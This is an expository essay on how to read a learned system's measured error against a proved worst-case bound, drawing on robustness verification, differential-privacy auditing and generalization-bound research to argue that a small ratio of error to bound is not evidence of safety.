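# Loose worst-case bounds as evidence that a learned system is safe

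## What is being compared when an error is reported as far below a bound?

A learned system, such as an image classifier or a language model, is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It can go wrong when the data it works on is altered, deliberately or by accident. Researchers can prove an upper limit on the error that any alteration of a given kind could cause, or they can test particular alterations and measure the error that results. They often publish both numbers, and when the measured error is much smaller, they tend to treat the gap as evidence in the system's favour. Agboola (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Latent Posterior Factors*, reports damage at "4% of worst-case". *Neural Paging* (2026), which covers how AI agents manage a limited working memory, reports that a proved limit "holds with large margin at all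 tested values".

How strongly the gap between the reported error and the bound supports a claim of safety depends on the largest error the alterations could actually cause. That number usually appears in neither the proof nor the test.

### Five numbers on one line

A corruption, from here on, is any change to a system's inputs, evidence, training data or weights, whether it came about by chance or an adversary chose it. Once somebody has settled which corruptions to allow and how to measure error, five quantities fit on a single number line:

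- e, the measured error: the error observed in a test, either as an average or as the maximum over the cases tried.
- w, the true worst-case error: the largest error that any allowed corruption can cause. Usually nobody knows it.
- U, the bound: a number that w cannot exceed, if the proof is right.
- M, the ceiling: the largest value the error measure can take for any system at all. For an error rate this is 1, or 100%.
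- t, the threshold: the largest error that is acceptable in use. The people who will rely on the system have to fix it before the test.

A competition for programs that check neural networks supplies real values. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list results for a small network that sorts the photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The allowed corruption may shift every colour value in a picture by up to 2/255 of its range, which is two steps on the usual scale of 256. A checking program worked through 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It proved that 66.04% of the images keep their correct label under every allowed corruption, and it ran out of time on 6.58%. By subtraction, the network gets the remaining 27.38% wrong, some of them as they stand and the others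 after a corruption that the program found. So e is 27.38%, U is 100% minus 66.04%, or 33.96%, and w lies somewhere between:

```
0%               27.4%       34.0%                    100%
|------------------|-----w-----|------------------------|
                   e           U                        M
```

The threshold t can fall anywhere on this line, since it comes from the use and not from the network.

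The measured error e depends on the test as well as the network. With no corruption, the same network gets 16.46% of the images wrong, so a tester who used only uncorrupted images would report e as 16.46%, while w and U would not change.

The order e ≤ w ≤ U requires two things. First, the test must stay within the allowed corruption. Every tested case is then among the cases over which w is the maximum, so neither the average nor the maximum error in the test can exceed w. Second, the bound must be sound, meaning that it holds for the system it describes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves bounds for networks that read long sequences, but it uses "sound" to refer to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, not to a deployed copy that rounds to 32 bits.

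An error can be reported as far below a bound even when the two numbers measure different things. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness is higher than the certified figure in every row of a comparison. But the attack limited the change to each feature, while the certificate limits the overall length of the change, and the measured figure leaves out cases the system got wrong before any attack. The paper concludes that the ordering is consistent with a conservative certificate but does not prove that the certificate is conservative, which seems right.

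Much of the literature reports accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, so proofs give the lower bound and attacks give the upper one. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), for instance, the lower bound on worst-case accuracy is certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the system answers correctly and for which it also has a proof of stability. The upper bound is accuracy under attack. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that a substantial gap often remains between the two bounds.

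### Three verdicts

For somebody who has to decide whether to use the system, there are three possible outcomes.

If U ≤ t, the system is proved acceptable, because the true worst case w cannot exceed U. If e > t, the system does not stay within the threshold, because the test has already found more harm than the user can accept. If e ≤ t but U > t, the question is undecided, because w may lie on either side of t.

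The CIFAR-10 network illustrates all three, using invented thresholds. If a user can tolerate 40% errors, the bound of 33.96% proves that the network is acceptable. If the user can tolerate only 20%, the measured error of 27.38% proves that it is not. A threshold of 30% lies between the two figures, so the verdict is "undecided". A tester who tried only clean images would measure 16.46%. That is less than half the bound, but none of the three conditions compares e with U. At the 20% threshold, the correct verdict on that evidence is still "undecided", and a harder search shows that the network fails.

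The competition scores tools on the same principle. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", even if it searched hard for a counterexample and found none. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool proved 1,982 properties in the main track and refuted 1,182.

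### Averages, worst cases and who picks the corruption

An average-case claim concerns the average error over many corruptions, while a worst-case claim concerns the error from the most harmful one. Testers can pick corruptions at random or search deliberately for harmful ones. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation within a given distance of an image, while probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. Average and worst-case errors can differ greatly. Suppose that one of a million possible corruptions causes an error of 1 and the rest cause none. The average error is then 0.000001, although the worst-case error is 1. A thousand random draws will miss the bad case about 99.9% of the time, but an adversary who knows the system may find it immediately.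 An average may be appropriate for random sensor noise, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training systems to withstand most perturbations instead of all, because worst-case training tends to be overly conservative. But U limits the worst-case error, so an average error below U does not show how far the worst-case error is below it.

Published measurements can be nearly as lopsided as the invented one. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the gap between a policy's total reward in a learned model of the world and its total reward in the real one, then divides the measured gap by that bound in 525 simulated set-ups. The median ratio was 0.0035 on one benchmark and 0.034 on the other, so the bound was typically about 286 times the measured gap on the first and 29 times on the second. The largest ratios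 were 0.9995 and 0.999, so at least one set-up on each benchmark came within about a tenth of a percent of the bound, which the medians don't show. The authors interpret a small ratio as a sign that the bound is loose, not that the model is good.

Many reported figures combine a worst case with an average. The CIFAR-10 bound, for example, covers the worst corruption of each image but is averaged over images, so it does not guarantee that any particular image is safe.

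### Two error measures

An error rate is the simplest measure, but it does not suit systems that output probabilities. Work on these systems often uses two other measures, each with its own upper limit.

The L1 distance measures how far a prediction moves when the input is corrupted. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each class's probability before and after the corruption. If a classifier gives cat, dog and toad the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the corruption and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after it, the L1 distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The distance is at most 2, because each difference is at most the sum of the two probabilities, and those sums add up to 2. It reaches 2 when all the probability moves from one class to another, as in a change from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Since any two predictions are less than 3 apart, a proof that the distance stays below 3 would give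 no information about the classifier.

The classifier's decision can change even when the L1 distance is small. If its probabilities start at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 and end at 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the distance is only 0.04, or 2% of the ceiling, but the answer changes from cat to dog.

Expected calibration error concerns whether a system's confidence matches its record. A system that is 70% confident in each of many answers should get about 70% of them right. To compute the measure, sort the predictions into bins by the confidence of the top class, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions over the classes cat, dog and toad, with five bins of equal width. Two of the bins are empty, and the other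 three come out as follows:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is about 0.104. Its maximum is 1, because two numbers from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 1. A system reaches that maximum only by being fully confident and wrong every time.

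The calibration error depends considerably on the analyst's choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give about 0.18 (counting the prediction at exactly 0.70 in the lower of its two bins). A low calibration error also does not mean high accuracy. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it never recognises a dog.

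### Testing, verification and certification

"Verified" has two meanings in this literature. When Agboola describes a theorem as verified with large safety margins, the word means that a measured value stayed below the proved bound in a test. In the research field called verification, it means a proof about a particular network.

Testing runs the system on chosen cases, so it gives no guarantee about perturbations that nobody tried, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Nobody could try them all, since even a simple image of a handwritten digit has more than 10^200 allowed neighbours, according to Mu and Lim. An attack, which searches for the most harmful allowed corruption, is a better test than random sampling, but a failed attack is just as hard to interpret. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the model may be robust or the search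 may have missed something.

A verifier takes a classifier, an input and a maximum perturbation size. It either proves that no perturbation within that limit changes the classifier's answer, or returns "unknown". Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever one exists. For common types of network, complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice the computation can become infeasible as the network grows. This is why the competition had time limits and why the checking program reached no result on 6.58% of images.

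A certification program returns a size within which the answer at a given input cannot change, rather than checking a size that somebody has proposed. The returned size is called a certificate. A complete verifier could also produce one by repeatedly halving the interval in which the largest safe size must lie. A certificate is only a lower bound on the largest safe size, so a small one may mean that the system is fragile or that the method of proof is crude.

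Robustness and certifiability are logically independent, as Brau and colleagues stress with an example in each direction. A network trained on data that included many distorted copies may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier, which separates its classes with a flat boundary, is trivial to certify because a formula gives the distance from any input to that boundary. If that distance is tiny, the classifier is easy to fool even though the certificate is exact.

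## Does a small ratio of measured error to bound support a claim of safety?

Agboola's "4% of worst-case" is a measured error divided by a bound, e/U. Whether 4% is good news depends on w, the true worst-case error, which lies somewhere between the two. Putting w into the quotient shows how it matters:

e/U = (e/w) × (w/U)

The first factor is the share of the worst possible damage that the test caused. It is 1 for a perfect attack and smaller for a weaker one. The second factor is the worst possible damage divided by the bound, so it is 1 when the bound is exact and falls as the bound gets looser. Neither factor can exceed 1 if the test stays within the allowed corruption and the bound is sound.

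A ratio of 2% can therefore arise because the test found the worst corruption there is (w = e) and the bound is fifty times too high, or because the bound is exact (w = U) and the test found only a fiftieth of the damage. It can also arise from many combinations of a loose bound and an incomplete test. We cannot tell from the ratio alone which explanation is more likely.

The bound divided by the measured error, U/e, is the largest factor by which the true worst case might exceed the measured error, as far as anyone has shown. If the measured error is 4% of the bound, the worst case could be up to 25 times what the test found. A smaller ratio of measured error to bound therefore leaves more uncertainty about the worst case, so it is odd to present it as evidence of safety.

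### Three systems with a threshold of 0.1

Suppose that a user can accept an error of at most 0.1, and that somebody who happens to know w fills in the whole table for three invented systems:

| System | e | w | U | e/w | w/U | e/U | Verdict from e and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2% | undecided |
| B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 2% | undecided |
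| C | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 80% | proved acceptable |

The user sees only e and U, so A and B look identical. A would in fact be acceptable, but B's worst-case error is nine times what the user can accept. C has the largest ratio of the three and twice the measured error of the others, yet it is the only one the user could adopt on this evidence.

Trained networks show the same pattern. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one network design by several methods to recognise handwritten digits, then tested the networks against corruptions that shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training, which uses the most harmful corruptions an attack can find, produced a network that got 6.17% of images wrong under attack. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could certify none of the first ten, so the bound stays at about 100% and the ratio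 is about 6%. TAPS, which also trains the network to be easy to certify, produced one that got 5.34% wrong under attack, with a bound of 6.05% and a ratio of 88%.

The TAPS network did better in the test and has a far lower bound, yet ranking the two networks by their ratios would put it last. The networks faced different attacks, but Mao and colleagues describe the one they used on certifiably trained networks as slightly stronger against such networks, so the difference does not favour TAPS.

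With a smaller corruption, of up to 0.1 per pixel, it is less clear which network is more robust. The adversarially trained network got 1.03% wrong, with a bound of about 100%, and the TAPS network got 1.42% wrong, with a bound of 1.48%. The adversarially trained network may be the more robust one, or it may be a system B. A user who can accept 1.5% errors has proof that the TAPS network stays within that limit, but no such proof for the adversarially trained network.

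### A looser bound gives a better ratio

If U is a sound bound, so is 10U, since an error that cannot exceed 0.05 cannot exceed 0.5 either. Replacing U with 10U for system C cuts the ratio from 80% to 8%, although the system and its test results are unchanged and the true worst case is still 0.045. The looser bound also proves less. At a threshold of 0.1, the verdict on C goes from "proved acceptable" to "undecided". The ratio therefore cannot be a measure of safety, because it improves when the bound is made looser.

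When better mathematics tightens the bound U, the ratio e/U rises, even though the system is no less safe. Research on privacy provides an example. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor, apart from a small allowance for rare events. The natural logarithm of that factor is the privacy loss. A loss of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and a loss of 8 allows about 3,000. Researchers prove upper limits on the loss, which correspond to U. Auditors attack the trained models to establish lower limits on the loss, which correspond to e.

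The standard private training method, DP-SGD, limits the influence of each record on every training step and adds random noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that adding up the privacy losses of all the steps gives a bound far above 10,000 for accurate networks. Later analyses prove bounds below 10 for the same algorithm. Suppose an audit measures a privacy loss of 1. That is less than 0.01% of the old bound but more than 10% of the new one. Better analysis made the ratio at least a thousand times larger, although the method leaks exactly as much as it did before.

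### What the measurement favours

A defender could argue that a small ratio of measured error to bound is some evidence of safety, even if it proves nothing. A common measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) defines as the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

Suppose a system is acceptable if w is at most 0.1 and unacceptable otherwise. Suppose also that we know from long experience with a test that 60% of acceptable systems and 30% of unacceptable ones have a measured error of 0.02. A result of 0.02 then favours "acceptable" by a factor of 2. Dividing this result by a bound U that was fixed before the test gives 0.02 if U is 1 and 0.002 if U is 10. Each quotient occurs in exactly the same runs as the original result, so its probabilities are still 60% and 30%, and the factor is still 2.

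The same holds when the measurement is continuous. Write p for the density of the measured error and r for the quotient e/U. The density of r is then U × p(e) under each hypothesis, and the two U's cancel:

[U × p(e | acceptable)] / [U × p(e | unacceptable)] = p(e | acceptable) / p(e | unacceptable)

This is a case of a rule that Mayo quotes from the statistician Savage: if the likelihoods from two experiments are constant multiples of each other, the two data sets are equivalent evidence about the unknown quantity.

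A low measured error e can be evidence of safety, and it is stronger evidence if the same test would rarely give a low e for a dangerous system. The bound had already ruled out every value of w above U before the test began. Dividing e by U gives no evidence beyond what e and U provide separately.

U is not always fixed beforehand. Researchers often compute it from the trained network's weights, so it varies between networks and may itself carry information. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied a method that pushes a range of possible values through a network layer by layer. They define tightness, the counterpart of w/U, as the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the computed one. In untrained networks, tightness falls as the network gets wider and deeper. Training on these same bounds raises it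 almost to 1, while other training methods barely raise it. A computed bound therefore depends on how the network was built and trained, so it may provide information about w beyond the limit w ≤ U. The evidence is then the pair (e, U), whose likelihood ratio depends on U.

That supports using the bound, but not the ratio. A low U is a good sign because it limits w. Dividing e by U reverses this, so that of two networks with the same measured error, the one with the higher bound looks safer. A high U is not a reliable sign of danger either, since the same work concludes that high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness. Anyone who thinks a computed bound is informative has a reason to report it alongside e.

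### Bounds and safety margins

Agboola and *Neural Paging* both use the word "margin", and the word may explain much of the ratio's appeal. A rope that breaks at 10,000 newtons and carries 1,000 is at 10% of its capacity, and it is safer than a rope at 90%.

But a bound differs from the capacity of a rope, which engineers find by loading ropes until they break. A rope could meet that load in use, and it would break. No corruption can push the error past a sound bound, so a margin below the bound doesn't protect against anything beyond it. Nothing in particular happens at U, and harm may begin far below it, as it does in system B. A higher capacity also makes a rope better, while a higher bound only means that less is known about the system.

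Of the five numbers, t, the error beyond which the user suffers harm, is closest to a capacity, and w is closest to the heaviest load. The real margin is therefore t/w, which is 2 for system A, 0.11 for B and 2.2 for C. Since w is unknown, the largest margin anyone can prove is t/U. That is 2 for C but only 0.1 for A and B, so neither A nor B has a proved margin. A looser bound lowers t/U, as it should. The ratio e/U wrongly uses the bound as the capacity, and it uses whatever error happened to be measured as the heaviest load.

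One published ratio comes close to being a real margin. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, lock a neural network by withholding a small set of its largest weights, about 5%, as a key. The owner adapts the network to new data by changing only those weights. A theorem guarantees that the adapted network's outputs will differ from those of a fully retrained network by no more than a chosen tolerance, provided the two sets of weights are within a certain distance of each other. For one image classifier the actual distance was 0.51 and the permitted distance 0.96, a "slack ratio" of 0.53. Across all the tasks the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.9.

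It matters that the ratio is below 1, because the weights could have moved further than the permitted distance of 0.96, and the guarantee would then no longer have applied. The guarantee is only approximate, because Wang and colleagues estimated the constants in the formula from statistics of the network. They also conclude that the bound is "safe but not excessively pessimistic", but their result does not support the second half of that claim. To test that, someone would have to move the weights past the permitted distance and see when the outputs drift beyond the tolerance.

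### Could a dangerous system have failed the test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test counts as evidence for a hypothesis only if the test is severe. This requires that the data agree with the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false.

Let the hypothesis be that the system is acceptable, w ≤ t, and let the test be whether e stays below U. The first part is easy to meet. The second fails completely, because with a sound bound every system passes, including the dangerous ones:

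probability that e ≤ U, given that w > t, = 1

System B passes, and it would pass however many times the testers repeated the experiment. When U is at the ceiling, even the worst possible system passes. The comparison with the bound therefore has no severity as a test of safety.

Comparing e with t can provide evidence of safety, because a dangerous system can fail that test. The probability that it fails depends on the search. Suppose one in every 1,000 allowed corruptions pushes system B's error above 0.1. A tester who tries 100 random corruptions and reports the largest error will miss all the harmful ones about 90% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. With 5,000 random corruptions, the chance of catching at least one harmful one is above 99%. A pass is then good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 allowed corruptions are harmful, but not that none are, as a worst-case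 claim requires. Changing U does not affect these probabilities.

Mayo also describes a fallacy that fits phrases like "4% of worst-case" rather well. In the example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor. It is still very weak evidence that the figure is 90%, because it does almost nothing to exclude 30% or 60%. A measured error far below the bound likewise refutes the idea that the system does its worst under every corruption, which hardly anyone believed. It does not rule out the possibilities that matter, such as a system that behaves well under most corruptions and terribly under a few.

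Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers disagree with Mayo about severity. They hold that once the data are in, the likelihoods of the competing hypotheses determine the strength of the evidence, however severe the test was. The dispute makes no difference here, because if dangerous systems produce a low e about as often as safe ones do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the severity is low, so the result is weak evidence on either view.

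### What the comparison does test

The comparison is still useful as a test of the proof and the program, and it sometimes catches real faults. If e exceeds U, then the theorem is false, the code does not do what the theorem assumes, or the test went outside the allowed corruption.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested a training program with a claimed privacy loss of at most 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard collection of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same collection plus one mislabelled image. They then tried to tell the two groups apart by how well each model fitted the extra image. Their rule correctly picked out 4,922 of the models trained on that image and wrongly picked 174 of the others. After generous allowance for chance, the two rates differ by a factor of at least 16. The natural logarithm of that factor,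 about 2.8, is a lower bound on the privacy loss, so the true loss is more than ten times the claimed limit. The program scaled the noise incorrectly, making it too small by a factor equal to the number of images in a batch. About 1,000 models would have been enough to disprove the claim.

Such faults are not rare. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on pairs of datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times. Among other checks, they compared the program's stated limit on one record's effect with the effect they measured. They found 13 violations that affect the promised guarantees in 12 open-source libraries. When the damage Agboola measured stays below the proved limit, that is likewise some evidence that the theorem and the code are correct.

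A small ratio is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a bug multiplies both the true worst case and the measured error by the same factor. Comparing the measured error with the bound detects the bug only if that factor exceeds U/e, the bound divided by the original measured error. At a ratio of 4%, both could grow 25-fold undetected. At the lower of Timor and colleagues' two median ratios, they could grow 286-fold. Nasr and colleagues show how much a closer comparison helps. They planted a bug in the noise of a program with a claimed privacy loss of 1.27. Their audit, which gets close to the true loss, detected the bug when the true loss was 1.57. Older, weaker audits still missed it at 2.17.

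A ratio near 1 is far more informative than a small one. The ratio is the product of e/w and w/U, where e is the measured error, w is the true worst-case error and U is the bound. Neither factor can exceed 1, so each is at least as large as the ratio. If the ratio is 0.9, the test found at least 90% of the worst-case error and the bound is at most about 11% too high. If the ratio is 0.02, each factor could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1. A high ratio doesn't show that a system is safe, since a system with e = 0.8 and U = 0.9 has a ratio of 0.89 and is clearly unsafe.

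Audits of DP-SGD have produced both small and large ratios. Because the proved limits on privacy loss were often uncomfortably high, some researchers conjectured that they greatly overstate the real leakage, and an early audit seemed to support them. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it detected a loss of less than 1 against a proved limit of 8. Nasr and colleagues then made better use of the same access to the training process and detected losses between 5.80 and 7.12, depending on the network and the statistical method. This raised the ratio from under 13% to as much as 89%. The earlier ratio was small because the test was weak, and the limit was in fact fairly tight, at least against an adversary with that much access.

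The question is still unsettled for an outsider, who usually sees only the finished model. Against the same limit of 8, Nasr and colleagues' audit from the outsider's position reached about 1.6 on one network. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) takes the defenders' view that when the proved limit is too high for comfort, an audit may serve as evidence that the real leakage is lower. That can be reasonable if the audit is strong, but the evidence then comes from the audit's strength rather than the size of the gap. *It's Our Loss* (2024) takes the neutral view that when the measured loss is far below the limit, either the attack or the analysis can be improved.

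Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, reduced the ratio to nearly zero. Audits usually work by planting a conspicuous record, such as a mislabelled image, and checking whether the model has learned it. Modi and colleagues added a filter that discards suspicious-looking records during training, and proved that it leaves the privacy bound unchanged. When they ran a broad set of existing audits on the finished model, the measured privacy loss fell to about zero. The filter may have made the training more private than the theory predicts, or it may only have removed the records that the audits depend on, in which case the field needs new tests. Modi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and warn that the measured value is no guarantee against attacks outside the set they tested.

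Experiments alone are unlikely to settle such cases, and according to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), they offer no hope of finding an algorithm's exact privacy level. The two factors can be separated when w can be calculated. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify how far an input can move before a prediction changes by more than a set amount. They tested a network that estimates the angle of a rotated digit. An attack succeeded within the search limit on 82 of 100 images, and on those it needed an average of 3.41 times the certified distance. They take this as a sign that the certificates are conservative, although a weak attack would also raise the figure. In two cases the attack succeeded inside the certified distance, which they attribute to estimation error, at a rate within what their statistical method allows.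 They also ran the method on simple artificial functions for which they could compute the true distance, so the certificates could be compared with it directly, without depending on the strength of an attack.

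## When does a bound say nothing, and what is it still good for?

Few systems are simple enough for anyone to calculate w, so most readers of a robustness paper have only the bound U and the measured error e. Before comparing the two, they should check whether U rules out anything at all. A bound can be empty in three ways, and each has a numerical test:

| Kind of empty bound | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
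| Vacuous | U ≥ M: the bound is at or above the ceiling | A limit of 1.35 on an error rate |
| Indecisive | t < U < M: the bound is below the ceiling but above the threshold | A limit of 33.96% for a user who can accept 30% |
| Inapplicable | Some measured quantity lies outside the range that the proof assumes, or e > U | A claimed privacy loss of at most 0.21 for a program that leaks at least 2.8 |

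A vacuous bound is useless as a limit for everyone, while an indecisive one is useless only to people whose threshold lies below it. An inapplicable bound is the most dangerous of the three because the number can look excellent but be a correct limit for a different system that meets the premises of the proof.

Checking a premise can require only dividing one number by another. For Wang and colleagues' locked networks, for example, the check is whether the slack ratio stays below 1.

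### Why counting parameters gives error rates above 100%

Vacuous bounds have their longest history in the study of generalization. A generalization bound limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. It concerns the average error on new data from the same source, not the damage a corruption can do, so here the average error takes the place of w.

The simplest such bound comes from counting. Suppose that training selects one of N possible models on the basis of m examples. For any single model that somebody fixes in advance, the error on the examples will rarely be far from the true error. But training selects the model after seeing the examples, so the proof has to allow for the chance that any of the N models looks better than it is. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the analyst chooses:

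true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

A network with 471,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 × 471,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 training images, the square root is about 9.7, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 970%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. With the same images, the square root falls below 1 only if the network has fewer than about 5,000 parameters.

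A more refined count uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of network could label in every possible way, but it does not help much. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the VC dimension is usually at least as large as the number of parameters, and that the bound drops below 1 only when the number of examples is about as large as the VC dimension. For images of 784 pixels, a first layer of 72 units has 56,448 weights, which is more than the 55,000 images.

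A better way of counting could not fix this. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of about this size on images with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. It got 0.7% of the training images and 50.8% of the test images wrong. A bound that depends only on the size of the network and the number of images must also hold in that case, so it cannot be below about 50%, however well the network does on real labels.

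### A bound that depends on what the network learned

Dziugaite and Roy escaped the problem with a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It applies to a randomized network, which picks its weights afresh from a probability distribution Q before every prediction. Q is a cloud centred near the weights that training found. The analyst also chooses a distribution P, called the prior, without looking at the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q:

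kl(a‖b) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

- a is the average training error of the networks in Q.
- b is their average error on new data, which the bound is meant to limit.
- kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. It is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they move apart, so a limit on it is also a limit on b.
- KL(Q‖P) is the divergence of Q from P. It measures how much information, in natural units called nats, it takes to get from the prior to Q.

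Their networks classified handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats and the training error a was 0.028. The right-hand side is about 0.094, including a small allowance for tuning the prior. The largest b that satisfies the inequality is 0.161, so the randomized network misclassifies at most 16.1% of new images.

The improvement comes from measuring information instead of counting parameters. The divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, while storing the parameters takes 15 million bits. Most weights can change a good deal without affecting the answers, so the cloud Q can be wide, and a wide cloud takes little information to specify.

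| Training data and network | Parameters | Test error of the randomized network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels, one layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Real labels, three layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Real labels, two layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| Random labels, one layer of 600 | 472,000 | 50.3% | 135.2% |

As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, their bounds were the first explicit non-vacuous ones for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. The bound is high for random labels, as it should be, with a divergence of 201,131 nats.

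The 135.2% figure comes from a simpler square-root formula. Putting the same numbers into the theorem gives about 98.9%. That is not vacuous by the definition, because it is below the 100% ceiling, but this is clearly a low standard, since tossing a coin would give an error of only 50%.

The bounds also cover the randomized networks and not the originals, which had slightly lower test errors. The 10,000 test images give a much tighter limit on the error. The original 600-unit network got 1.8% of them wrong, and the usual allowance for chance adds only half a percentage point. But a test can't explain why large networks generalize, which is what Dziugaite and Roy were trying to do.

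### Bounds that rise when the error falls

Other researchers tried to tighten the counting bounds by using the size of the weights instead of the number of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one image at a time, until each network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a wide margin.

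The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training images, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error falls to about 37% of its original value, and the bounds grow by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The formulas for the bounds divide by √m, but they also include the product, over all layers, of how strongly each layer can amplify its input. That product alone grew roughly in proportion to m. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches of images.

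Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble to uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these proofs. This technique sets a single limit on the gap between training error and true error that holds for every classifier in a set. They constructed examples in which every classifier in the set has a true error of at most some tiny ε, yet any two-sided limit of this kind must be at least 1 − ε. This is true even when the set includes only the classifiers that training would produce.

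This happens because each learned boundary is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities that depend on the training data. For almost any sample of data, the set contains a classifier, trained on different data, whose irregularities fall on exactly that sample. This classifier gets almost all of the sample wrong and nearly everything else right, so its gap is close to 1, and the uniform limit must be at least that large. PAC-Bayes bounds were also nearly vacuous in these examples. The result leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

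### "Non-vacuous" as a word for a trend

In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) responded to this finding with a training method that keeps the weights small. With this method, the main components of the two bounds fell along with the test error as the training set grew. Tsai and colleagues concluded that the bounds were non-vacuous.

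Following the trend of the error is a weaker property than being below 1. The plots show the logarithm of certain products of the weights, and a falling curve does not show that the bound is below 1. A bound that falls from 10,000 to 1,000 as the error falls is vacuous throughout.

A bound can also be below the ceiling without tracking the error. Of the six networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained on real labels, the one with the lowest test error had the second-highest bound, though all six test errors were very similar. A reader who sees a bound called "non-vacuous" should therefore check both its value and the ceiling.

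### How one bad region empties a bound

Another family of bounds is based on robustness. The analyst divides the input space into regions and asks how much the loss can differ between a training example and any other point in the same region. If the difference is small, good results on the training examples carry over to new data. The older bounds take the largest difference in any region and add it to the training error.

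*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) shows why a bound based on the largest loss difference in any region fails for error rates. The loss on a single input is 0 or 1, so if a region contains one training example that the classifier gets right and one possible input that it gets wrong, the difference in that region is 1. The bound is then at least 1, whatever happens in the other regions. If the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier must make some mistakes, so its bound is also vacuous.

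Averaging over the regions should help. If one of 10,000 equally common regions is bad, it adds 1 to the maximum but only 0.0001 to the average. Than and colleagues tried this on 20 public image classifiers with 10,000 regions:

| How the bound treats the regions | Range over 20 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Worst case in the worst region | 1.337 to 1.527 |
| Worst case in each region, averaged over regions | 1.333 to 1.527 |
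| Average within each region, averaged over regions | 0.551 to 0.917 |
| Average loss in each region, without the training error | 0.444 to 0.625 |

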